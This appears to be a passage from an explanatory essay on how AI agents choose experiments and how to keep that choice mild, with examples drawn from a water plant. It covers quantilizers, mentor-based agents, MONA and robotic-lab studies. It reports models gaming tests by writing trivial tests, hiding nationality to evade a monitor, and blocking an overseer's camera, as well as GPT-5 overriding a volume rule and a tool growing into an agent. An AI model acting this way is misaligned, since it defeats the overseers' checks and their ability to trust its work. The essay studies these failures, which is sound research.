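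Errors in the agent's estimate of harm matter more over the longer period. With one year at stake, the agent could miss nine tenths of the harm and still choose the district trial. With 30 years at stake, it chooses the town trial unless it estimates that exposing the whole town would do more than 72 points more harm than exposing one district. If the true difference were 100 points and the agent estimated 45, it would wrongly choose the town trial. For a goal that can always be achieved on a larger scale, such as supplying clean water to as many towns as possible, there may be no limit to how much is at stake.

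### Practising before the crossing

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) gives the best evidence that a goal can make exploration safer. Its opening example is Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two very tall buildings in 1974 and would have wanted to practise on a similar rope a few feet off the ground. The paper's algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), looks for safe situations, like the low rope, where it can learn about similar but dangerous ones.

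Its designers give the agent three kinds of knowledge at the start. The agent knows a set of actions that are safe, it knows which actions are immediately dangerous, and it has a measure of how similar the effects of different actions are. It then repeats these steps:

1. It works out the best route to its goal, assuming that everything it is unsure of will turn out well.
2. If it has already shown that every action on the route is safe, it follows the route.
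3. If not, it finds the unproven actions on the route that it could take from where it is known to be safe.
4. It practises safe actions that resemble those unproven ones, and the actions it would need to get back afterwards.
5. When it has enough evidence that an unproven action has a safe way back, it adds that action to the safe set.

The agent doesn't check the safety of actions that lead away from its goal. For example, a plant agent that had no use for ten times the normal dose would never investigate whether that dose was safe.

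Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and eventually comes close to the best safe policy. This is a much stronger guarantee than keeping the risk small at each step, because small risks add up.

They tested ASE in two simulated worlds. One was a grid with five islands separated by dangerous squares, where the agent had to jump between islands and slipped sideways 60% of the time. The other was a platform game with surfaces of sand, ice and concrete. The table shows the average number of unsafe states each method reached.

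| Method | How it explores | Unsafe states (grid) | Unsafe states (platform game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Max | Tries everything | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy | Takes a random action some of the time | 915 | 768 |
| MBIE | Tries only what might help it reach the goal | 85 | 83 |
| ASE | As MBIE, but proves that actions are safe first | 0 | 0 |

Aiming at the goal greatly reduced the number of unsafe states reached. R-Max reached 59 times as many as MBIE on the grid and over six times as many in the platform game. But MBIE still reached more than 80 in each world, because some dangerous actions lay on promising routes. The safety check brought the number to zero. R-Max and ε-greedy also reached no unsafe states when Roderick and colleagues added the same check, but they took many more poor steps than ASE before they learned the task.

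In the platform game, the agent started on an island with sand on the left, ice in the middle and concrete on the right, and it could make the full jump to the next island only from concrete. ASE saved effort by exploring only the right side, while the safe version of R-Max explored more widely.

The experiments use small simulated worlds, and the comparison of poor steps comes from five runs of each method. Only these experiments support the claim that aiming at the goal saves effort, because the proof doesn't show it. The guarantee also assumes that the designers have correctly identified which actions are immediately dangerous and which are similar. If nobody told the plant's agent that corrosion was a danger, ASE could add regime B to its safe set while B was corroding the town's pipes.

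### Costs the agent does not count

The argument from the ceiling and the argument from search are both correct, because they concern different losses. The ceiling limits only how much the agent will give up of the things it counts, such as money, staff time or exposure that carries a penalty. It therefore prevents wasteful experiments, but not experiments whose harm the agent doesn't count. If exposure carries no penalty, the town trial involves no extra loss that the agent counts, and it is worth 2.4 points more than the district trial. Afterwards, running two more town trials would still be worth a little to the agent, because together they could overturn the first result, and they would again involve no loss that it counts.

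How the agent counts harm also matters. ASE considers an action's usefulness only if the action is safe, so raising the stakes from one year to 30 would not make an unsafe trial acceptable. A penalty for harm can't guarantee this, because a large enough benefit will outweigh any penalty.

When weighing an experiment's downsides, designers might easily leave out the growth of the agent's own role. *Tools want to become agents*, a post written in the spirit of Armstrong's argument about satisficers, considers an AI that only looks for the best plan within its owners' resources. One of those resources is the AI itself, which is smart and might be able to improve itself. For almost any goal, the best plan might therefore be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, or to have people consult it so often that it becomes one in effect. At the plant, the most informative plan might be to install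 a permanent network of sensors that the agent controls.

One reader of the post objected that a tool told to do a limited job and stop wouldn't create an agent that carried on, just as Google Maps doesn't send you to Timbuktu when you ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Another replied that a tool told to suggest a plan and stop could still suggest a plan that turned it into an agent. A third complained that the whole case rested on what such systems "may" do, without any probabilities. That complaint seems fair, because the post shows that a search for the best plan could favour a larger role for the AI, but not how often it would.

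A commenter's example is closer to an ordinary design mistake. A machine has one module for type A problems and another for type B. Its owner asks it to solve a type A problem as cheaply as possible, so it sells the type B module. Similarly, an agent looking for the cheapest informative trial might use up coagulant that the town keeps for floods, unless someone has put a price on the reserve.

### Choosing by information gain alone

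A designer might try to avoid these problems by giving the agent no goal except to reduce its uncertainty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes one version of this, the Scientist AI, which would hold a probability distribution over theories. It would suggest experiments to researchers at random, with a higher probability for those that would provide more information about which theory is right. A neural network trained on simulated experiments would estimate the information gain.

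Choosing at random is milder than always taking the top experiment, but the most intrusive trial still ranks highest. The town trial would give 0.92 bits of information, the district trial 0.71 and the jar test 0.28. If the probabilities were proportional to these numbers, the system would suggest the town trial 48% of the time, the district trial 37% and the jar test 15%.

Switching from value to information gain also makes the town trial look better. Its advantage over the district trial is 8% of the value of perfect information in points, but 21% of the available bits. The town can subtract a penalty for exposure from a score in points, but to subtract one from a score in bits, it would first have to decide how many bits an illness is worth. The maximum score may also be higher. It is 1 bit if the only question is which regime is right, but it could be thousands of bits if the condition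 of every pipe were also in question.

Choosing experiments for information gain removes the incentive to use the lenient test that helped B get permission. An agent that wants only to know which regime is right has no reason to prefer B, and it would choose a more accurate test because the lenient one provides only 0.37 bits. But it would also have reason to make its trials as clear as possible. If illness best showed the difference between the regimes, the most informative trial might be one in which more people drank the water for longer, including those most likely to fall ill.

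## How could the choice of experiments be kept mild?

An agent that chooses experiments by value of information or information gain may still pick the most intrusive one. Designers can instead take part of the choice away from the agent. Each way of doing this limits what the agent can learn, and most still leave some way for strong optimisation to return.

### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues show that an agent that must try everything ends up destroyed or incapacitated. They propose instead an agent called Mentee, which only has to do as well as its mentor in the long run. At each step, Mentee chooses whether to take the action that is best according to its current beliefs or to explore by letting the mentor pick the action. At the water plant, the mentor could be an experienced operator who might run the usual regime, order a jar test or trial regime B in one street, while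 Mentee watches what happens.

Mentee hands over more often when it expects to learn more. Let V_{m,k} be the number of bits that it expected, k steps ago, to gain from following the mentor for m steps. The probability that it hands over the next step is

β = Σ_m Σ_{k=0}^{m−1} [1 / (m²(m + 1))] × min{1, (η/m) V_{m,k}}

The sum covers periods of mentoring of every length m. The fractions add up to 1, so β can't exceed 1. The designer sets the constant η, and a larger η makes Mentee hand over more readily. An estimate for an m-step period stays in the sum for m steps, so the mentor has a chance to finish a long exploration that looked informative at the start. The bits include what Mentee would learn about the mentor's habits as well as about the world.

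Cohen and colleagues prove two results about Mentee, assuming that rewards far in the future count for little. The first is that, with probability 1, the chance that Mentee hands over to the mentor falls to zero. If that chance kept rising above some fixed level, Mentee would keep following the mentor and gaining information, but like BayesExp it has only a finite amount to learn. The second is that Mentee's long-run value is at least as high as the mentor's. Once Mentee has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what its own way of working and the mentor's would each earn, and it would change its own if that earned less.

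They tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid. Some squares held dispensers that gave a point 75% of the time. About one square in five held a trap that, once entered, gave −30 points at every step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than its mentor and higher than three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor choose only about 6.7% of its steps. This was a favourable test, because the mentor never made a fatal mistake and its behaviour was simple to model.

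The safety of Mentee's exploration depends on the mentor, and nothing makes the rest of its behaviour safe. Cohen and colleagues warn that the agent could generalise badly from what it has seen and destroy itself while acting on its own beliefs. When Mentee isn't handing over to the mentor, it takes whichever action it expects to bring the most reward, so it is still a strong optimiser. Its rule would let it run ten times the normal dose, which no operator has ever tried, if it expected that to bring the most reward.

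A mentor who could veto dangerous actions would help. Cohen and colleagues agree that this would be the better arrangement if people could recognise every dangerous action in time. But people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed it. For example, an operator might well approve an odd sequence of valve settings that they would never have thought of themselves.

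### Acting only as the mentor might

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a stricter agent. It keeps a finite list of hypotheses, each covering how the world works and what the agent's advisor might do in every situation. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and, for a while, follows the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any other hypothesis on the list implies that the advisor would never take that action in that situation. If one does, the agent delegates the step to the advisor. It also drops hypotheses that have become too unlikely.

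Suppose the agent wants to run regime B on a cloudy day. Under one hypothesis the operators sometimes do this, and under another they never do, so the agent delegates. If it then sees an operator run B on a cloudy day, it can rule out the second hypothesis and run B itself from then on.

Kosoy proves that this agent comes close to the best policy, even in a world with fatal traps, if the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action in every situation. Making the agent's planning horizon 10,000 times longer cuts the upper limit on its average shortfall to a tenth and increases the number of steps it delegates roughly tenfold.

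The agent can therefore do much better than its advisor, because it can always do what the advisor does only occasionally. A quantilizer can't go that far, because its base distribution limits how often it takes a rare action. Kosoy's agent may take an action every day that operators take once in 10,000 decisions. This is safe only if the advisor's rare actions are as safe as its common ones. Kosoy also defines a trap as an action that destroys long-run reward, so an action that makes households ill without lowering the measured reward isn't a trap. If an operator occasionally takes such an action by mistake, the agent could take it regularly.

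Kosoy's proof requires a finite number of situations, but the river at a plant is never exactly the same twice. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) drop that requirement in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their agent measures how similar situations are and asks for help when the current one isn't similar enough to any it has learned about. They prove that its average shortfall from the mentor and its rate of asking for help both fall towards zero.

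This can take a very long time. Their bound on the total shortfall grows in proportion to T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where T is time and n is the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. If the agent needs only one measurement, such as the cloudiness of the river, it must run 16 times as long to halve the bound on its average shortfall. With three measurements it must run 256 times as long, and with ten, about four million times as long.

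| Agent | Worlds the proof covers | What the mentor must be like | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Any that a computer could simulate | Safe, but not necessarily skilled | At least the mentor's performance |
| Kosoy's agent | A finite list, each with finitely many situations | Never enters a trap, sometimes takes the best action | Nearly the best possible performance |
| Plaut and colleagues' agent | Infinitely many situations, with similar ones calling for similar actions | Not necessarily skilled | Nearly the mentor's performance |

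The agents also differ in what they can learn about things the mentor never tries. If no operator ever runs regime B, Kosoy's agent won't run it either, so it will never find out whether B is better. Mentee might run B, but only if its untested beliefs favour it, and without the mentor's protection. An agent that uses similarity to decide when to ask can miss changes that don't show up in its readings. If the pipes corrode between two days with similar readings, the agent won't know that it should ask.

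### Drawing tests from the usual ones

A quantilizer can choose tests as well as regimes. Suppose the operators choose the jar test 90% of the time, the district trial 9.9% and the town trial 0.1%. The agent ranks the tests by value of information, which puts the town trial at the top. It then draws from the best fraction q of the operators' choices.

The table shows how often the agent runs each test, the average value of the information if the agent then takes the action that looks best, and the average harm from exposure. The agent's score here leaves out the town's earlier penalties for exposure, which were 5 points for the district trial and 50 for the town trial.

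| q | Jar test | District trial | Town trial | Value of information | Harm from exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 18.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 19.8% | 0.2% | 19.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 99% | 1% | 27.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 27.2 | 9.5 |
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 29.4 | 50 |

By the general rule, the harm is never more than 1/q times what the operators' own choices would cause. At q = 0.1, the agent gets most of the available value and rarely runs the town trial. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 0.2 points of value but raises the harm by about 4 points. However, at q = 0.1 the agent also stops running jar tests, because they aren't in the top tenth. As a result, the quantilizer exposes households in all of its tests, while the operators do so in about 10% of theirs. A designer who looked only at the 1% chance of a town trial would miss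 this.

If the score included the harm from exposure, the district trial would rank first and the town trial last. With q = 0.1, the agent would run the district trial 99% of the time and the jar test 1% of the time, and would never run the town trial. Quantilizing therefore doesn't remove the need to score the harm designers already know about.

The limit also applies to each choice separately. If the agent chooses a test every week with q = 0.1, the chance that it runs at least one town trial in a year is about 41%, compared with 5% for the operators. The town would have to decide in advance how many tests the agent may choose, or have it draw a whole year's programme of tests at once. The agent would also not discover a new kind of trial that was gentler and more informative if no operator had ever run it.

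Building a quantilizer is also difficult. A commenter on the newsletter of the research group Forethought describes training one as an open problem. Best-of-n selection, in which a program asks a trusted model n times and keeps the best answer, avoids this training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers' distribution and the trusted model's.

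Every candidate comes from the trusted model, so the program can't return a test that the model would never suggest. How often it returns a rare one depends on n, the number of suggestions it draws. If the model suggests each kind of test as often as the operators run it, the best of 10 suggestions is a jar test 35% of the time, a district trial 64% of the time and a town trial 1% of the time. With 100 suggestions, the program picks the town trial about 10% of the time, and with 1,000 it does so 63% of the time. The bound grows slowly with n but has no ceiling, so drawing more samples can turn this mild method back into a strong search.

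### Rewarding each step by approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, doubt that designers could easily tell how strict a quantilizer's cut-off should be or which distribution it should draw from. These researchers at Google DeepMind propose a way of training agents that they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that lead to high total reward, including rewards many steps later. With MONA, the agent gets credit for a step only through

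r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The training doesn't look ahead itself, so it takes later effects into account only through the overseer's estimate.

When an agent chooses an experiment, the chain of arrows from its choice to its points can ordinarily give it a reason to influence the result. MONA breaks this chain because the agent's reward for the choice doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. Using the criterion for control incentives described earlier, Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent can have an incentive to control every later situation and reward, while a MONA agent can have one only for the present situation, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent that wanted permission to run regime B would therefore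 gain nothing at the time from designing the lenient test, unless the overseer approved of the design.

The MONA paper tests its method in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass, in effect designing an uninformative experiment on its own work. Its measured reward rose, but the code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

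In another setting, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality, which in this invented data always predicted the right answer. The ordinarily trained model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

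The remaining setting was a small grid where an agent was meant to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the original team's released data for a neural network version. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA agent never blocked it and completed the task as intended in 99.9%.

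That overseer had exact foresight, which no real overseer has. Heath replaced it with a program that had learned from examples to tell intended behaviour from cheating. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath thinks the agent may have learned too little, since he trained it for at most a few thousand steps, while the original experiments used about a million. An agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

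### When the overseer doesn't see the point

Approval has to depend on the plan rather than its results. Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on results in the loan setting, approving each summary according to how well a fixed copy of the model then decided from it. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the tone again, because the copy responded to it. Similarly, if the town approved tests according to how good the outlet readings were in the following months, it would reward the agent for tests that led to regime B, whether or not B was better.

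Heath notes the same difficulty for automated science. An overseer who approves of experiments because their results are statistically significant encourages the agent to collect data selectively, stop when the results look good or change the hypothesis afterwards. An overseer who approves only of following a plan fixed in advance may restrict the agent too much for it to discover anything.

An overseer who judges plans can approve only those they understand. Suppose the agent works out that measuring iron in the water at night would reveal corrosion. Adding these measurements to a district trial would raise its accuracy from 95% to 99% and use 1 point of staff time. After the penalty for exposure, the ordinary trial is worth 22 points and the improved one 23.4. But an overseer who doesn't know what night-time iron has to do with corrosion sees only a wasted point of staff time and scores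 the improved trial at 21, so the agent learns to run the ordinary one.

The same rule protects the town if the agent wants the night measurements for a bad reason, for instance because they make regime B look better than it is. The overseer can't tell the two cases apart, so the agent doesn't learn to seek the measurements in either case. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. They think an agent trained with MONA would find it difficult or impossible to learn a move like AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant.

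The agent could explain its reasons before the overseer decides, which might get the iron measurements approved. But then it would also get credit for persuasive but wrong explanations. The overseer could also take longer over each judgement, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest setting up prediction markets or even whole research projects to work out the approval. However, traders who notice that a plan will score well might not mention that it does so by cheating.

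If the overseer's approval exactly matched the reward an expert would go on to get after each step, MONA would do at least as well as that expert, a guarantee close to Mentee's. The agent improves on the expert by choosing the best single step, and relies on the expert's judgment of everything after it.

Strong optimisation returns within that single step, because the agent still looks for the action with the highest approval. With 240,000 possible trials to choose from, it may find the one whose harm the overseer most underestimates. MONA doesn't protect against harm done in one step, and a town trial could be one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough that no single one could do unacceptable damage. They also point out that removing an incentive doesn't guarantee how an agent will behave. It might stumble on a long-range trick, or have picked up long-term goals elsewhere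 in its training. In 2025 they presented MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and didn't recommend it for the systems of the time.

### Letting someone else run the tests

Designers can also split the work so that the system that suggests experiments can't carry them out. In the Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues use a predictor that learns from a fixed dataset, and put any goal-directed behaviour in ordinary program code outside the predictor. People can read and audit this code, which calls the predictor and may use predicted consequences only through explicit criteria, mainly safety conditions.

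The predictor also serves as a guardrail. Before the code acts, the predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the code acts and if it does nothing. If acting raises the log-odds of that harm by more than a set threshold, the code stops and may fall back on a safe alternative.

Limiting the rise in log-odds means limiting how many times larger the odds may become. Suppose the town lets the odds at most double, and that the chance of an outbreak of stomach illness this month is 1% if nobody runs a trial. A district trial that raises the chance to 1.5% would be allowed, because the odds would become about 1.5 times as large. A town-wide trial that raises it to 3% would not be allowed, because the odds would roughly triple.

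The guardrail is strictest about harms that are otherwise very rare. If the chance of sudden corrosion is one in 10,000 under regime A, and the predictor estimates 1% for a trial of B, the odds rise about a hundredfold and the code blocks the trial. But that estimate is uncertain because nobody has tried B in these pipes. The guardrail therefore tends to block the trials from which the town would learn most about new dangers, and the uncertainty remains. People would have to override the guardrail or find a gentler test.

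The predictor can also underestimate danger. Bengio and colleagues' safety argument compares it with the best conclusions anyone could draw from its data and prior, so the argument doesn't cover dangers that the data fail to reveal. It also doesn't cover people misusing an honest predictor.

How the proposer searches matters even if it can't run trials itself. Suppose a tenth of the 240,000 possible trials are dangerous, and the guardrail catches all but one in 1,000 of those. It lets through 24 dangerous trials and perhaps 216,000 harmless ones. A proposer that picked among these at random would pick a dangerous one about once in 9,000 tries. A proposer that picked the most informative trial would be much more likely to pick a dangerous one, since informative trials tend to expose more people. Separating the proposer from the people who run the trials therefore keeps the choice mild only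 if the proposer is also mild, or if those people don't simply take its top suggestion.

Having people run the tests slows learning, but the delay can be small. The agent that looked for the right dose by halving the range needed only ten jars, so a person would have to approve ten tests. The delay matters more for experiments with thousands of steps, where each choice depends on the last result. For these, the town could have code run the steps under limits that people set once, such as a maximum dose and a fixed set of jars.

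### Staying with tests that do no lasting damage

An agent that may experiment only in a simulation can search very hard without harming anyone during the search. But its findings are limited to what the designers built into the simulation. If the simulated pipes don't corrode, a million simulated years of regime B will show no corrosion. Farquhar and colleagues think even a poor simulator has one advantage, because training in it gives the agent no incentive to exploit real-world features that the simulator lacks. However, they expect that approving actions based on their simulated results would lose most of MONA's benefits.

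Strong optimisation returns when someone acts on the results by choosing the regime that scored best in a simulation. Because of the optimizer's curse, part of that regime's score probably comes from the simulator's mistakes. Kosoy proposes delegation for tasks such as surgery or controlling a spacecraft, where simulations leave out too much of the physical world for designers to rely on training in them. Plaut and colleagues similarly object to training only in laboratories where every error is recoverable, because sufficiently general agents will meet new situations outside the laboratory and may then behave unpredictably.

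Real but reversible tests avoid part of this problem, because real river water contains things that nobody thought to simulate. Cohen and colleagues compare this approach to childhood. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that a mistake may break an arm but not a neck, until the child can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

Reversible tests are also easy to repeat. If each jar test were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, an agent that followed the majority of seven would be right about 97% of the time, more often than with a single district trial. With thirteen, it would be right over 99% of the time, more often than with the town trial. But repeating a test removes only random errors. If half of a jar test's errors arose because jars don't contain old pipes, every jar test would share those errors, and the majority would be right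 at most 90% of the time, however many tests the agent ran.

This restriction may still be worth accepting for the plant. At 90% accuracy the agent expects 94 points, so the jar tests are worth up to 24, while a district trial is worth 22 after subtracting the points lost to exposure. But if the decision stands for 30 years, the jar tests are worth up to 720 points and the district trial 805, so the town would give up at least 85 points to avoid exposing anyone.

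The town could reduce that loss by making more of the real system safe to test. Engineers could dig up a few lengths of old pipe and run water dosed under regime B through them in a yard, where nobody would drink it. They might lose some pipe but would learn something about corrosion that neither jars nor a simulator could show. They would still have to wait as long as the corrosion takes, and judge whether the samples resemble the rest of the network. An agent restricted to such rigs could also ask for more and more of them, as with the robotic laboratories in the Parkinson's example, so the town would need to limit their number as well as what each one does.

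## What do current AI systems do when they choose their own experiments?

Language models already choose experiments, mostly in games and simulations but also in at least one real laboratory. Their behaviour can show whether models choose tests sensibly, and what they do to get information when little restrains them. It can't confirm or refute the guarantees that come with a quantilizer or a mentor, because nobody built these systems as mild optimisers.

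### Which button to press

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on simple bandit problems. In the main one, the model chooses among five buttons, one of which gives a reward 60% of the time and the other four 40%. The model sees only the results of its own presses.

In a test of 500 presses, GPT-4 with a basic prompt permanently stopped pressing the best button in over 60% of runs. It behaved much like a greedy rule that presses each button once and then always presses the one with the highest average so far. The best button has a 40% chance of paying nothing on its first press, and there is an 87% chance that at least one of the others pays. So in about 35% of runs, the best button starts with an average of zero while another has a higher one. An average above zero never falls back to zero, so the rule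 never presses the best button again.

Only GPT-4 explored well, and only with a prompt that hinted that it should explore, gave the average result for each button and told it to reason step by step. It failed when the same prompt listed the raw results instead of the averages.

Newer models are better at the arithmetic. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, gave models a finished record of button presses and asked which button had done best. GPT-5-mini was always right. In a harder task, where the best action depended on a written description of a room, every model they tried, including GPT-5.2, did worse than a simple linear regression. But when there were too many options to test, such as possible titles for a research paper, the models were good at suggesting a short list to try.

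A model that can interpret a record of results won't necessarily collect a good one. In the two-button tests of *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models explored too little both when the buttons were equally good and when one was clearly better. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, didn't change their underlying strategy. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models chose 50 times which of two other agents to give a job to. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one.

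### Exploring or re-testing

Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, put the same choice in a simulated laboratory. A model has 60 measurements, ordered four at a time, to find the best of 160,000 candidates, only 7% of which work at all. Each reading has a typical error of about 7%, and about 15% of orders fail. The model can measure a new candidate or re-test one that looked good. At the end it names one candidate, which the simulation scores on its true value.

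The table gives results for an invented set of candidates and for real measurements of the protein GB1, with the names scrambled so that models couldn't answer from memory. The best possible score is 8.76 in both. The last row gives results for a simple fixed rule, which re-tests its best candidate a set number of times per round and otherwise tries small changes to it.

| Agent | Re-tests, invented data | Final pick, invented data | Re-tests, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 |
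|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Fixed rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On the invented data, every model picked a worse candidate than the fixed rule did. The comparison favours the rule a little, because Karim and Keon chose its number of re-tests after seeing which number worked best. GPT-6.1 Sol's lead on GB1 is uncertain.

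Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 measured an average of only four and two different candidates, respectively, per GB1 campaign. They seem to have run out of new candidates to propose. A list of untried candidates cut re-testing in all three models that re-tested most, while a summary of their own readings hardly changed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little. It often relied on a single high reading, which exposed it to the optimizer's curse. Re-testing its top candidates in the last round would have recovered only about a quarter of what it lost by picking the wrong one.

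In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models choose experiments from seven real datasets on subjects such as proteins and catalysts. No set-up decisively beat the average statistical method across all seven. The models wrote about exploring in 92% of their reasoning, but mostly chose experiments close to the past ones listed in their prompt. When the researchers removed that list, the models explored more widely.

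The models also overreacted to new data. Their strong beliefs tended to weaken with the next results, a sign that earlier results had moved those beliefs too far, because a rational agent can't predict which way its beliefs will move. The evidence is indirect, since another language model had to extract the beliefs from the models' written reasoning.

These models were trying to explore but did it badly. They did somewhat better with a statistical tool that estimated uncertainty. They may look mild because they stay close to familiar experiments, as a quantilizer does, but this mildness comes from a lack of ability. Taylor and colleagues expected such mildness to become harder to rely on as systems improved.

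### Asking the most informative question

Researchers can also calculate the worth of each question for the model. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, did this for the game of 20 Questions, in which a player tries to identify a hidden animal, celebrity or thing. On each turn, their method does the following:

1. The model lists possible answers, and the program discards any that conflict with earlier replies.
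2. The model proposes a set of questions.
3. The program estimates each question's expected information gain from the model's own probabilities for the replies.
4. The program asks the question with the highest estimate.

In an illustration by Choudhury and colleagues, the player knows that the person is a man born in the 20th century. Asking whether he is European would give 0.80 bits of information, but asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal would give 0.01 bits, because the reply would be almost as uncertain even if the player knew who he was.

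The table shows how often GPT-4o found the answer, out of 100 games of each kind.

| Who chooses the question | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, without a list | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The model, from its own list | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| The program, by information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Across six models, the method raised the win rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with asking the model directly for a question. The models could already propose good questions but were poor at recognising the best one, so the large improvement comes from searching for the highest-scoring question.

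This is a form of best-of-n selection, because the program can choose only from the model's suggestions. Choudhury and colleagues limited the search to save computation, not to keep it mild. The most informative question in a guessing game does no harm, but the most informative test at the water plant is the town trial, which could do harm.

*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) trained models to ask informative questions, rewarding them for each question's expected information gain and for finding the answer quickly. Training more than doubled a small model's success rate at 20 Questions. The trained models beat BED-LLM in two of four comparisons, using less than 4% of the computation per game. The small model also got better at seeking information in a medical diagnosis test it had not trained on.

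Hartmann and colleagues treat asking good questions and knowing when to stop as separate skills. At first, their model rarely guessed a specific answer, so they began by training it without any reward for information. Training also makes it harder to check how a system chooses its experiments, because the trained model's criterion is somewhere in its weights, while BED-LLM's is in a program that people can read.

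### Six rounds in a robotic laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way of making proteins without living cells, in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months. GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts for each mixture, received the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round.

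GPT-5 designed whole plates, each with 78 different mixtures in four copies. A program rejected any design that broke rules on ingredients, volumes, layout or control samples. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' instructions, and people prepared and loaded the materials. The model requested new ingredients so often that the researchers had it rank them, then bought the ones that were available for sale.

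Some valid designs never ran, because the researchers had GPT-5 produce about twice as many as they needed. They selected from these in different ways:

| Round | Plates | How the researchers selected designs | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Score from another language model | GPT-5 had no earlier results |
| 2 | 32 | Score from another language model | It had the first results, and more precise dispensing |
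| 3 | 64 | Score from another language model | It could use some of the ingredients it had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | At random | It had internet access, data tools and a paper on the best known recipe, and the DNA and cell extract were better |
| 5 | 62 | At random | Little |
| 6 | 128 | Score on its reasoning, against a list of criteria from experts | Little |

In the last round, as in approval-based training, the score depended on GPT-5's plan rather than the experiment's result. But costs also fell in the two rounds with random selection, and some of the best mixtures came from designs that had scored poorly. So progress in this laboratory apparently didn't require searching for the top-rated design.

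The best mixture made protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe. It also made 27% more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues took the $698 from another group's published figures and did not run the two recipes side by side. They also changed several things at once before the fourth round, when performance jumped, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5's choices. They did not compare GPT-5 with a statistical method given the same number of tests, which matters because such methods often did as well as language models in the study by Akke and colleagues.

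OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that the work needed human oversight. Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins and could detect nine of them.

These experiments were much more like jar tests than district trials, because each mixture was a fiftieth of a millilitre in a sealed plate and the model could try tens of thousands without exposing anyone. In one design, GPT-5 tried to override the required amount of one liquid to make room for other ingredients, which made the mixture larger than the rules intended. The program had no check for this until the researchers added one after the plate had run. The mistake was harmless here, but a similar gap in the limits on a water plant might cause harm.

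### Knowing when to stop

An agent that weighs the value of information would stop using a source that no longer helps. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave models questions to answer with a search tool, then made the tool return unrelated text. The models whose judgments they recorded called these results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models stopped searching and answered in at most 7% of cases.

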